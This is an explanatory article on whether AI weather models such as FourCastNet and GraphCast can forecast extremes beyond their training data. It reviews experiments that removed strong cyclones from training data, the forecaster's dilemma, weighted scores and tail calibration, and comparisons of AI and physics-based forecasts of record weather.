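In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The networks trained on the full data and those trained on the randomly cut data both forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering. None had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days, which is 8 hPa below the cut-off. Sun and colleagues note in a later summary that Lee reached 960 hPa in ERA5, 28 hPa below the cut-off.

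The other storms followed the same pattern. When started from the weak phase, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day. Once the real storm approached 988 hPa, the strengthening in their forecasts slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa. When started from the strong phase, with a pressure already lower than in any tropical training state, they forecast that the storm would weaken. A few of the 5,100 forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because their rollouts had become unstable and were about to blow up.

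Sun and colleagues describe this as a relaxation towards the intensities the networks had seen in training. Kang and colleagues found a different drift in image models, whose outputs moved towards an overall average. Here the forecast still contained a cyclone, and its track was about as accurate as the one from networks trained on the full data, but the storm was too weak. A forecaster looking at the map would have seen an ordinary, believable hurricane.

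The fault did not show up in the near-equal global scores either, or in the scores for tropical weather or for cyclones of Categories 1 and 2. The networks trained on the full data already forecast Category 5 storms somewhat too weak, and removing the strongest storms from the training data made this bias much worse.

### What the controls rule out

A smaller training set can't explain the failure, because networks trained after a random cut of just as many states did about as well as those trained on the full data. The random cut spared every state with a strong cyclone, which raised the share of such states from a quarter to a third, but this doesn't seem to have given those networks a visible advantage.

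An unlucky training run or starting state is also a poor explanation, since all five networks failed and each was run from 51 starting states. The strong-phase forecasts rule out a failure to predict that a major cyclone would form, because their starting state already contained one. The good tracks show that the networks kept track of the storm, but they are limited evidence because a cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, and those winds aren't rare.

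These controls don't rule out the possibility that the cut itself may have biased the forecasts. The team removed every state below 988 hPa and the two states before it, because part of the training used forecasts two steps ahead. A storm at 990 hPa therefore stayed in the training data only if it did not deepen past 988 hPa in the next 12 hours. If a third of all storms at 990 hPa deepen to 986 in six hours, a third stay at 990 and a third weaken to 994, the average outcome is 990. Removing the storms that deepen raises the average to 992, so a model that learned perfectly from the remaining data would forecast that storms at 990 hPa weaken.

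Networks trained on such data may forecast storms that stop strengthening near the cut-off partly because they learned the altered record correctly. This matters less if the starting state shows which storms are about to deepen, because the network can then distinguish those storms from the ones left in the data. The random cut doesn't test for this effect, because it didn't select states by what followed them. A natural record without a Category 5 storm would have less of this problem, because it still includes the hours before its strongest storms.

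The gap in the experiment is also wide, because the networks had to forecast Category 5 storms after training on nothing stronger than Category 2. A forecasting model in regular use has trained on decades of data that include Category 5 storms, and at worst has to go a little beyond them. The experiment shows that FourCastNet can't extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, but not how well it would forecast storms slightly stronger than those in its training data.

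### Why some strong storms helped and others did not

The cut was based only on conditions in the tropics, so the training data still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues think these did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms because tropical and mid-latitude storms work differently.

A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released when water vapour condenses, and its winds peak close to the centre, whereas a mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and has a different wind pattern. When Sun and colleagues plotted wind against pressure, wind in the tropics rose markedly as pressure fell below 1,000 hPa. Between 40 and 60 degrees north the relationship was much looser, and very low pressure often came with light winds. A network takes in all 20 variables over the whole map, so a deep Atlantic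 winter storm and a typhoon are very different inputs even if their central pressure is the same.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones forecast strengthening for every western Pacific test storm, from both starting phases, and those trained without strong Atlantic cyclones did the same for the Atlantic. Many of these forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks did about as well as those trained on the full data.

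This result surprised the team because coastlines, mountains and latitude all leave traces in the weather fields that implicitly reveal the location, so the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. It evidently learned something about cyclones that carries over from one ocean to another.

The transfer was only partial on the other storms. Sun and colleagues suggest that these networks did worse than the ones with full data because they had fewer intense cyclones to learn from. That is plausible for the western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the removed cyclones, but less so for the North Atlantic, with only about 9% of the removed states. Some of what a network must learn about strong Atlantic hurricanes may be specific to that basin.

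### Winds that do not match the pressure

If FourCastNet had learned the physics of weak cyclones, the same physics should have carried it to strong ones. Sun and colleagues checked one basic law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward push of the pressure field around a cyclone roughly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

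Here $Z$ is the height of a constant-pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind speed around the centre, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ the Coriolis parameter, which accounts for the Earth's rotation and depends on latitude. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 kilometres from the centre, the pressure surface must rise outwards by about 5.4 metres per kilometre for a wind of 50 metres per second, but by only 1.4 metres per kilometre for a wind of 25 metres per second. Anyone who knows the pressure field can therefore compute the corresponding wind.

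In ERA5, the wind computed from the pressure field matched the actual wind at all distances from the centre. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the two differed within about 200 kilometres of the centre, most of all in forecasts from the strong phase. The computed wind was about as strong as the actual wind, but it peaked too far out.

The networks trained on the full data broke the balance about as badly as the networks trained without strong cyclones, but they forecast Category 5 storms far better. The imbalance therefore can't be the main reason for the failure, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the missing examples. The check is also evidence against the idea that these networks forecast strong cyclones by working out how wind and pressure fit together, because the successful ones got this relationship wrong. However, it tested only one balance at one height in the atmosphere, and a network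 could follow other regularities that matter more for how storms strengthen.

### Dubai's rain and the idea of translocation

When a storm flooded Dubai in April 2024, rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast still forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. AIFS, the AI model that ECMWF runs, did similarly well, as did ECMWF's physics-based model, which the team did not analyse.

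They distinguish two ways a network could manage this. It could learn from weaker storms around Dubai and go beyond them, which they call extrapolation, or it could learn from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which they call translocation. The transfer between oceans in the FourCastNet experiment is an example of translocation.

The Dubai storm was a mid-latitude type of cyclone, and the training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Pressure, wind and humidity around Dubai were each within their local ranges during the event. Only their combination, a strong southerly wind carrying very moist air, was new there, and it was common elsewhere in those latitudes.

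The team then computed how much GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai responds to small changes in the input at every point on the globe. The forecast depended mainly on nearby conditions, but even for a single six-hour step it responded to points from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They read this as a possible route for learning from distant storms. This is indirect evidence at best, because the calculation shows which inputs affect a forecast, not which training cases shaped the network's parameters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a wide reach doesn't guarantee translocation. Parameter sharing is a simpler route. Networks like GraphCast apply many of the same parameters everywhere, so training on a storm over Florida adjusts parameters that later produce the forecast for Dubai.

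The direct test would have been to retrain GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms, but that was too expensive. Instead, the team trained the finished model a little further on data from 2008 to 2017, with rain in similar storms capped at 30 mm per 12 hours everywhere except around Dubai. If GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weather, the cap should have made no difference. But the forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. The model still forecast the right pattern of winds and pressure, its global scores over 72 test dates hardly changed, and its forecast rainfall in the tropics, where the cap did not apply, was almost unchanged.

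This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another, but weaker evidence against extrapolation. The cap left the strong storms in the data with false rainfall, so the extra training taught GraphCast that very moist southerly winds bring no more than 30 mm. A network that had never seen such storms would not have learned this rule and might have forecast more rain.

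The team's further evidence against extrapolation comes from the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which each brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although it had trained on storms with up to 126 mm. The team argues that a model that underestimates storms within its training range is unlikely to predict rainfall beyond it. But choosing storms because they turned out the wettest makes underestimates more likely, and the shortfall has another likely cause.

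Smoothing can make forecasts of heavy rain too low. Neural networks tend to learn large-scale patterns before small-scale ones (spectral bias), and heavy rain is mostly small-scale. FuXi, a third AI model, forecast 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead, which shows that it could produce more rain than anything in its training data for the city. Five days ahead, it forecast only about 25 mm, below the local maximum in that data, mainly because it had blurred the storm. Sun and colleagues accept that smoothing could also have hidden some real extrapolation in GraphCast.

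The Dubai study covers only one storm and uses ERA5 rainfall, which has known weaknesses. Its most useful lesson is that a successful forecast of a local record doesn't show that the model can extrapolate. A test of extrapolation needs events more extreme than any of their kind anywhere in the training set, as in the FourCastNet experiment.

### Generating a storm is easier than forecasting it

A more recent removal experiment appears to contradict the FourCastNet result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a network that takes the first hours of rain from a storm over southeast Texas and generates hourly rainfall maps for the rest of the storm. StormGen uses diffusion, the technique behind AI image generators, which turns random noise step by step into a realistic picture. Each new sample of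 noise gives a different continuation of the storm.

The researchers withheld from training the 96 stretches of storm with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. That share did not fall systematically with storm severity.

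The 64 continuations for Hurricane Harvey each started from a single hour of rain and lasted between 32 and 96 hours. The available record of the storm covers 71 hours. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median continuation produced 268 mm of rain in the first 24 hours, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data, though the reference value was within the spread of the continuations.

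StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. A forecaster has to predict from the present state whether an extreme storm is coming, which the FourCastNet networks had failed to do, and it makes an error whenever it predicts one that doesn't come. Tsao and colleagues specified in StormGen's inputs that the storm should be extreme, though they left out the withheld storm's own duration and peak. Because every test storm was extreme, the test would have barely penalized a generator that made everything too wet. StormGen also serves a different purpose, since an engineer testing a drainage system wants a range of plausible storms and doesn't need to know which one will happen next week.

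The test also withheld only storms that were both long and extreme at their peak. The remaining data could still include long storms with moderate peaks and short storms with extreme ones, so StormGen may have had to combine familiar values more than exceed them. The test did not check whether the generated storms obey atmospheric physics. The FourCastNet team had named this as the unproven part of any claim that generative models can go beyond their data.

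Readers should treat the preprint with some caution. Its summary and main text give different figures for how many flood responses the generated storms cover, and according to the text, the scenarios in that illustration are altered historical storms used in place of StormGen's output. A comparison with a short-range forecasting network uses constructed examples, and the reference rainfall comes from a weather model, not directly from gauges. These problems don't invalidate the experiment with the 96 withheld storms, but independent researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

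A similar test on coastal flooding had a less favourable result. *SurgeGen* (2026) describes a generative model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm pushes ashore. The model was trained on storms of Categories 0 to 4 and tested on Category 5. On the paper's measure, its error was 0.75 for the categories in the training data and 5.05 for Category 5. A method based on decision trees had a similar error for the training categories, 0.80, but an error of 20 for Category 5.

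### How far the FourCastNet result carries over

FourCastNet dates from 2022, and forecasting centres now have better models. Sun and colleagues expect these models to fail to extrapolate too, because they also learn from past examples to map one state of the atmosphere to the next, though they call the wider implications speculative. Their reasoning is sound, since training data without strong cyclones doesn't determine how such a network will forecast them, whatever its architecture. But we can't tell from this argument how large the error would be.

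There is some evidence that FourCastNet's architecture is particularly poor at this. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) used a physics-based model to simulate how a 2017 California storm would differ in a warmer climate, then checked whether AI models given the same altered starting conditions kept that difference. FourCastNet's architecture lost almost all of it within 24 hours, and a later relative of that architecture did even worse. In a milder test, which used a past climate instead of a future one, the AI models generally showed a weaker difference than the physics-based model.

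The training method may matter more than the architecture. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measured how strongly various models muted extreme heat and cold, and the differences followed training choices, such as the weights in the error measure, more closely than the type of network. AIFS hardly muted the Pacific Northwest heatwave, while FourCastNet 3, the newest of its line, muted the Texas freeze the most. It is therefore hard to dismiss the removal experiment on the grounds that its architecture is old, but a model trained differently might fail less badly.

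Newer models do well on many real extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, and the two in operational use outperformed the IFS ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. A forecasting office has no reason to remove strong storms from its training data, so these results matter more to it than the removal experiment. But the models tested had trained on decades of strong cyclones, so their success doesn't show that they could have forecast such storms after training only on weaker ones.

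Transfer between regions probably occurs in other models too, because it appeared in both FourCastNet and GraphCast, which have very different designs. The direct evidence for the failure to extrapolate comes only from FourCastNet, which was trained to give single forecasts. A network trained to output a distribution might at least give less certain forecasts when a storm falls outside its training data, as the simpler networks of Kang and colleagues did. FourCastNet's forecasts for Lee showed no such uncertainty, since all 255 had the hurricane weakening at the start. Removing the strongest storms from the training data of a modern ensemble model would show whether this false confidence comes from the missing storms or from the way FourCastNet was trained.

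## How much error would a perfect forecaster make on extreme outcomes?

Retraining a weather model without the strongest storms in its training data takes a lot of computation, so most evidence about extremes comes from testing finished models. Researchers pick out the cases with the most extreme outcomes and measure the error on those alone. The forecasts for these cases are often too mild, but a perfect forecaster's would be too, so this error doesn't by itself show that a model fails to extrapolate.

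Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know this evening, tomorrow's high has a 90% chance of being 30 °C and a 10% chance of being 40 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average, 31 °C. Its expected squared error is 9, compared with 10 for a forecast of 30 °C and 90 for 40 °C. Training a network on squared error teaches it to predict this average, called the conditional mean. When the temperature does reach 40 °C, even this forecast is 9 degrees too low. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, note that AI weather models trained to give single forecasts tend to smooth out extremes.

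### A benchmark with normal distributions

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let the outcome be the sum of a predictable part with variance 0.9 and independent noise with variance 0.1, both normally distributed around zero. The outcome then has variance 1, so its value is also its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part exactly and issues it as the forecast. Its overall RMSE is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, which is the lowest possible.

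Now take only the days with a particular outcome $y$. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the distribution of the perfect forecast $X$ on those days, where $\sigma^2$ is the unpredictable share of the variance:

$$X \mid Y = y \;\sim\; N\!\left((1-\sigma^2)\,y,\; \sigma^2(1-\sigma^2)\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the forecasts average $0.9y$ and have a standard deviation of 0.3, so

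$$\text{Bias}(y) = -0.1\,y, \qquad \text{RMSE}(y) = \sqrt{0.01\,y^2 + 0.09}.$$

The table shows values calculated from the formula for several outcomes, not measurements of real forecasts. The last column is for a forecaster who issues a random draw from the correct distribution instead of its mean.

| Outcome | Bias of either forecast | RMSE, conditional mean | RMSE, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
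| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| All cases | 0 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The bias arises because an outcome 3 standard deviations above the mean usually combines a strong predictable signal with noise in the same direction. On average, the signal contributes 2.7 standard deviations and the noise contributes 0.3, which the forecaster can't predict. If one standard deviation is 5 °C, the forecast for a day 15 °C hotter than normal is on average 1.5 °C too low.

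The perfect forecaster's bias grows linearly as the outcome becomes more extreme, even though this model has no training data and therefore no edge. Zhang and colleagues interpret a nearly linear growth of bias in AI forecasts of records as a sign of an implicit cap, but linear growth alone isn't enough to establish a cap. The slope is more informative. A forecaster whose output stopped at some maximum would have a slope of −1, because each extra degree in the outcome would add a full degree to the error. The perfect forecaster's slope here is −0.1.

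The slope depends on how predictable the outcome is, and so does the gap between the error on extremes and the overall error.

| Predictable share of the variance | Overall RMSE | Bias at an outcome of 3 | RMSE at an outcome of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.32 | −0.3 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.55 | −0.9 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.71 | −1.5 | 1.58 |

Weather is harder to predict further ahead, so even a perfect forecaster would make larger errors on extremes at longer lead times. A large bias in forecasts of extremes one day ahead is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in the model than the same bias ten days ahead.

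A perfect forecaster also predicts too few extremes if it issues only the mean of the possible outcomes. If 90% of the variance is predictable, 0.135% of outcomes are more than 3 standard deviations above average, but only 0.078% of the forecasts are, or about six for every ten such outcomes. Above 4 standard deviations, there are about four forecasts for every ten outcomes. Counting how often a model's single forecasts exceed a record therefore has the same weakness as measuring their bias on records, because even a perfect forecaster would fall short.

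### Why a single draw is no better

The comparison with a random draw matters because a single run of a physics-based model produces one possible course of the weather, not an average over many. Wessel and colleagues argue that such a run does not shrink towards the conditional mean, so comparing it with a network trained on squared error confuses differences in the type of forecast with differences in quality.

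Unlike the conditional mean, a random draw adds its own noise to the predictable part, so it has the same variance as the outcomes, 1, and exceeds 3 exactly as often as they do. But its noise is unrelated to the noise in the outcomes, so only about 45% of the draws above 3 fall on days when the outcome is also above 3.

On days with an outcome of 3, the draws average 2.7, the same as the conditional mean, because their extra noise averages zero regardless of the outcome. Their bias is therefore the same, but their RMSE is larger, 0.53 compared with 0.42. If a single physical run has a smaller error on extremes than a conditional mean does, the difference in forecast type can't fully explain this, at least in this model. The run may contain better information, or it may tend to forecast extremes in general. A real run comes from a model with its own errors, so it isn't a draw from the correct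 distribution. A model that runs too hot everywhere, for example, would do well on hot records.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Exaggeration pays when only extremes count. If the perfect forecaster in the table adds 0.3 to every forecast, its bias at an outcome of 3 disappears and its RMSE there falls from 0.42 to 0.30. Its overall RMSE rises from 0.32 to 0.44. More generally, adding an amount $b$ to a perfect forecast reduces the error at outcome $y$ whenever

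$$0 < b < 2\sigma^2 y.$$

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who expects to face questions only after an extreme event has to choose between an honest forecast that will look bad and an exaggerated one that will look good. The researchers simulated 10,000 cases in which only a third of the variance was predictable and compared three forecasters. The first was perfect, the second ignored current information and always gave the long-run distribution, and the third, the extremist, always added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

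| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but it is smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes. Switching to the CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution, doesn't help, because the problem comes from selecting which cases to score.

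The mathematics behind the CRPS results is stark. A proper score is one that gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports what they believe. If $g$ is the true density and each case's score carries a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the best density to report is no longer $g$ but

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

Scoring forecasts only when a record is broken gives outcomes above the record a weight of 1 and outcomes below it a weight of 0. For the town with a 2.3% chance of breaking its 40 °C record, the best strategy is then to predict a record with certainty every day.

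Businesses and economists face the same problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and wants to know whether its demand forecast was any good. If the shop reviews only days when it sold out early, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem too low.

Lerch and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in US economic data from 1985 to 2011. Of four models for economic growth, one whose parameters changed over time had the best CRPS for the current quarter, 0.292, compared with 0.330 for a simpler version with fixed parameters. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler version scored slightly better, 0.654 to 0.659. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models implausibly appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

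The dilemma is much weaker when the outcome is highly predictable. With 90% predictability, the extremist's addition of 2.5 would improve the forecast only for outcomes beyond 12.5 standard deviations, which practically never happen. Selecting cases by outcome can therefore explain a modest shortfall in tomorrow's temperature forecast, but not an enormous one.

### Choosing cases by what the forecaster knew

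The bias disappears if researchers choose cases using only information available when the forecast was made. Across all days when the perfect forecast is 2.7, the outcomes average 2.7. Some reach 3 and others only 2.4, and selecting by outcome would keep the first group and drop the second.

This holds for any such selection, whether by the forecast itself, the dryness of the soil or the distance of the starting state from the training data. If $A$ is a group of cases chosen this way, a forecaster that issues the true conditional mean $X$ has

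$$E[X - Y \mid A] = 0.$$

A clear bias in one of these groups is a real fault, which can't be said of a bias on record-breaking days.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping by the forecast for this reason, but doing so can make a single physical run look too extreme even when it is a random draw from the correct distribution. On days when the draw is 3, for example, the outcomes average only 2.7. Grouping by the input (the starting conditions) avoids this problem as well, because the draws and the outcomes then have the same average within each group.

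### Scores that count every case

Researchers can also keep all the cases and put the emphasis on extremes into the score. The simplest way is to fix a threshold in advance, ask each forecaster for the probability $p$ of exceeding it, and compute the Brier score:

$$\text{BS} = (p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the outcome exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The average runs over every day, so false alarms count. For the town with a 2.3% chance of a record, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.0225. Saying 50% every day would score 0.25, and predicting a certain record would score 0.977.

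The honest forecast has the best Brier score, but never predicting a record scores 0.0230, which is only slightly worse. When an event is rare, nearly all days are easy to forecast, so a small difference in the average score can reflect a large difference in usefulness. The Brier score also doesn't measure how far the outcome exceeds the threshold, so a record broken by half a degree counts the same as one broken by five degrees.

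The threshold-weighted CRPS, or twCRPS, includes the size of the excess. The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and the weighted version lets the user decide which thresholds count:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, o) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le z\}\right]^2 dz.$$

Here $o$ is again the observed value. The score stays proper because the weight depends on the threshold $z$, not on the outcome. If $w(z)$ is 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it, we can easily compute the score for an ensemble by replacing every value below $t$ with $t$, in both the forecasts and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) derives this form from a more general theory.

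With a threshold of 40 °C, an ensemble of 37, 39, 41 and 43 °C becomes 40, 40, 41 and 43 °C. The table uses the same ensemble estimate of the CRPS as before.

| Outcome | CRPS | twCRPS above 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 42 °C | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 39 °C | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 35 °C | 3.33 | 0.17 |

An outcome of 35 °C is far from all the members, so the CRPS is high. The twCRPS is low, because whether the temperature reached 35 or 39 °C doesn't matter to someone concerned with heat above 40 °C. It isn't zero, because two members wrongly predicted heat above 40 °C. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error after the same replacement of values below 40 °C with 40 °C. A forecast of 38 °C and an outcome of 42 °C give a score of 2 °C, and a forecast of 43 °C and an outcome of 35 °C give a score of 3 °C.

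In the simulation with the three forecasters, the twCRPS above the top 5% threshold was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the long-run distribution and 0.575 for the extremist. The score ranks them correctly but barely separates the perfect forecaster from the long-run distribution, which uses no current information.

Comparing real forecasts by twCRPS also needs care. In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) compared GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based US model with a much finer grid, on 32 months of rain gauge data. They set the threshold at each station's 99th percentile of six-hour rainfall. When they used only the value at one grid point, GraphCast had the better twCRPS at every lead time up to two days, even though it predicted heavy rain far less often than it fell.

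The likely reason is the double penalty. If HRRR places a downpour 20 kilometres from where it falls, it is penalised for both the false alarm and the miss, while a smooth forecast without a downpour is penalised only for the miss. Loveday and Hertneky therefore also treated all the grid points around a station as an ensemble, covering about the same area for both models. HRRR then did better at short lead times but not at longer ones. A forecast with a good twCRPS is useful for decisions above the threshold, but it may not produce realistic extremes.

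Weighted scores also run out of data as the threshold rises. If no outcome in the test set exceeds $t$, the twCRPS for each case is

$$\int_t^{\infty}\left[1 - F(z)\right]^2 dz,$$

which no longer depends on what happened. The forecaster that gives extremes the least probability wins. Lerch and colleagues saw this in simulations with 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the twCRPS stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured one that made extremes too rare. Scoring only the extremes rewards exaggeration, but weighting a region with hardly any outcomes can reward the opposite.

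### Are the probabilities of extremes right?

Even with more data, no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, according to a proof cited in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024). Weighted scores have the same limitation. Allen and colleagues therefore propose checking directly whether the forecast probabilities are correct above a high threshold, a property they call tail calibration. One part of the check covers how often extremes occur, and the other covers how severe they are.

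For the frequency, add up the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold $t$ over all cases, and divide the number of actual exceedances by the total:

$$\text{Occurrence ratio} = \frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_i \left(1 - F_i(t)\right)}.$$

If the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold add up to 8 days over a year, but 12 days actually exceed it, the ratio of observed to expected days is 1.5 and the probabilities were too low. A ratio below 1 means they were too high.

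For the severity, take each outcome $y$ above the threshold and find where it falls in the part of the forecast distribution that is also above the threshold:

$$z = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 40 °C and a 2% chance of more than 42 °C, and the outcome is 42 °C. Then $z = (0.98 - 0.90)/(1 - 0.90) = 0.8$. Over many cases, the values of $z$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, extremes are more severe than forecast. This part selects cases by outcome, but it avoids the dilemma because it applies the same condition to the forecast distribution.

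Both parts are necessary, since a forecaster can predict the right number of extremes and still get their severity wrong. Good overall calibration guarantees neither, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) also stresses. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out over all cases but not in the tail.

Passing the check doesn't prove skill, however. In a simulation with a million cases, Allen and colleagues included a forecaster that always issued the long-run distribution. It was perfectly calibrated in the tail because, over the whole sample, extremes occurred as often as it predicted. But when the team sorted the cases into three groups by information that a better forecaster would have used, its probabilities were wrong within the groups, while the ideal forecaster passed in every group. Cases can also be sorted by how familiar the input is,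 which makes tail calibration useful near the edge of the training data.

### Evidence that would show a failure to extrapolate

The most direct sign would be a bias that appears only when the starting state is unfamiliar. Irreducible noise can't cause this bias, because the cases are selected using only the input. The familiar and unfamiliar cases should otherwise be similar. If most of the unfamiliar cases came from deserts, for example, a model that is always too cool over deserts would also appear to have this bias. With 90% predictability, it takes about 40 independent cases to distinguish a bias of 0.1 from chance. One heatwave can cover thousands of grid cells, but these amount to far fewer independent cases.

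Tail calibration can give similar evidence. If the occurrence ratio stays near 1 up to the highest value in the training data and then climbs steeply, the forecaster probably has trouble beyond that value. A ratio that is already 1.5 at moderately high thresholds suggests a more general problem, such as an ensemble with too little spread.

When only single forecasts and a list of extreme outcomes are available, the normal model gives a rough benchmark slope of $-\sigma^2$. Dividing the overall mean squared error by the variance of the outcomes gives an estimate of $\sigma^2$. If that ratio is 10%, the benchmark slope is −0.1, and noise would not explain a slope of −0.8. The benchmark is less useful for small discrepancies, because real weather isn't exactly normal and heatwaves may be harder to predict than ordinary days, which would make even a perfect forecaster's slope steeper. For an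 imperfect model, the benchmark is also steeper than it should be, because the estimate counts the model's avoidable errors as noise.

Controlled experiments can avoid the problem. In the cyclone removal experiment, the test storms were equally unpredictable for every network, so a consistent difference in error must come from the training. The LSTM flood forecasts that stopped rising as rainfall increased are also evidence of model error, because they are implausible whatever the true flow would have been.

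## Do AI models forecast record-breaking weather worse than physics-based models?

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind than three leading AI models. In October, Wessel and colleagues reported that two newer AI systems forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. These findings can both be right because the first study tested single forecasts and the second tested ensembles, in different years and partly against different estimates of the true temperature. The reason the older AI models did badly is less clear, and neither team's explanation fully fits the evidence.

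### A quarter of a million records in one year

Zhang and colleagues looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that fell outside the ERA5 range for 1979 to 2017. They defined a separate record for each variable, calendar month and land grid cell outside Antarctica, using four values per day. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They did not update a record after it was broken, so a place that stayed above its record for three days could count several times.

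The heat records made up about 0.09% of the temperatures in the test, too few to affect the overall scores much.

The definition of a record affects where and when records appear. Old heat records were usually set in the afternoon, but the main test covers only midnight and noon UTC, which is probably why South America, Southeast Asia and Australia had few records or none. More appeared there when the team checked 06 and 18 UTC instead, and HRES still outperformed the AI models. Records are also defined by calendar month, so days at the warm end of a month are more likely to break them. With a 31-day window centred on each date, the number of heat records fell to 90,471, and HRES again outperformed the AI models.

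The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all land temperatures in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES at most lead times, and for wind all three did. For record-breaking values, HRES had the lower RMSE at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The same happened in 2018 (without FuXi), in every season, and in both the tropics and higher latitudes.

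Zhang and colleagues published these errors as curves without listing the values. The axes in their May 2026 slides run from 1 to 4 °C for the overall temperature error, 1 to 8 °C for heat records and 2 to 10 °C for cold records, which gives an idea of the scale. The confidence bands around the curves are probably too narrow. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the number of independent cases is far below 162,751.

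### Does the bias show a cap?

The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the temperature broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit "soft cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. A perfect forecaster's bias also grows linearly, so only the slope can show whether they are right.

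The slides show the bias of two-day forecasts for events that beat the old record by at least a given margin, up to 6 °C. A heat forecast that never exceeded the old record would be more than 6 °C too low on average for the 6 °C group. The axis for heat ends near −5 °C, so even the worst model's average forecast exceeded the old record, which rules out a hard cap at that record.

A soft cap near the old record is still possible. If the worst model's bias does reach −5 °C, its forecasts averaged only a degree or two above the old record when the temperature was at least 6 °C above it. Noise alone would not explain this, because if 90% of the variance is predictable, a perfect forecaster's bias grows by only 0.6 °C over those 6 degrees.

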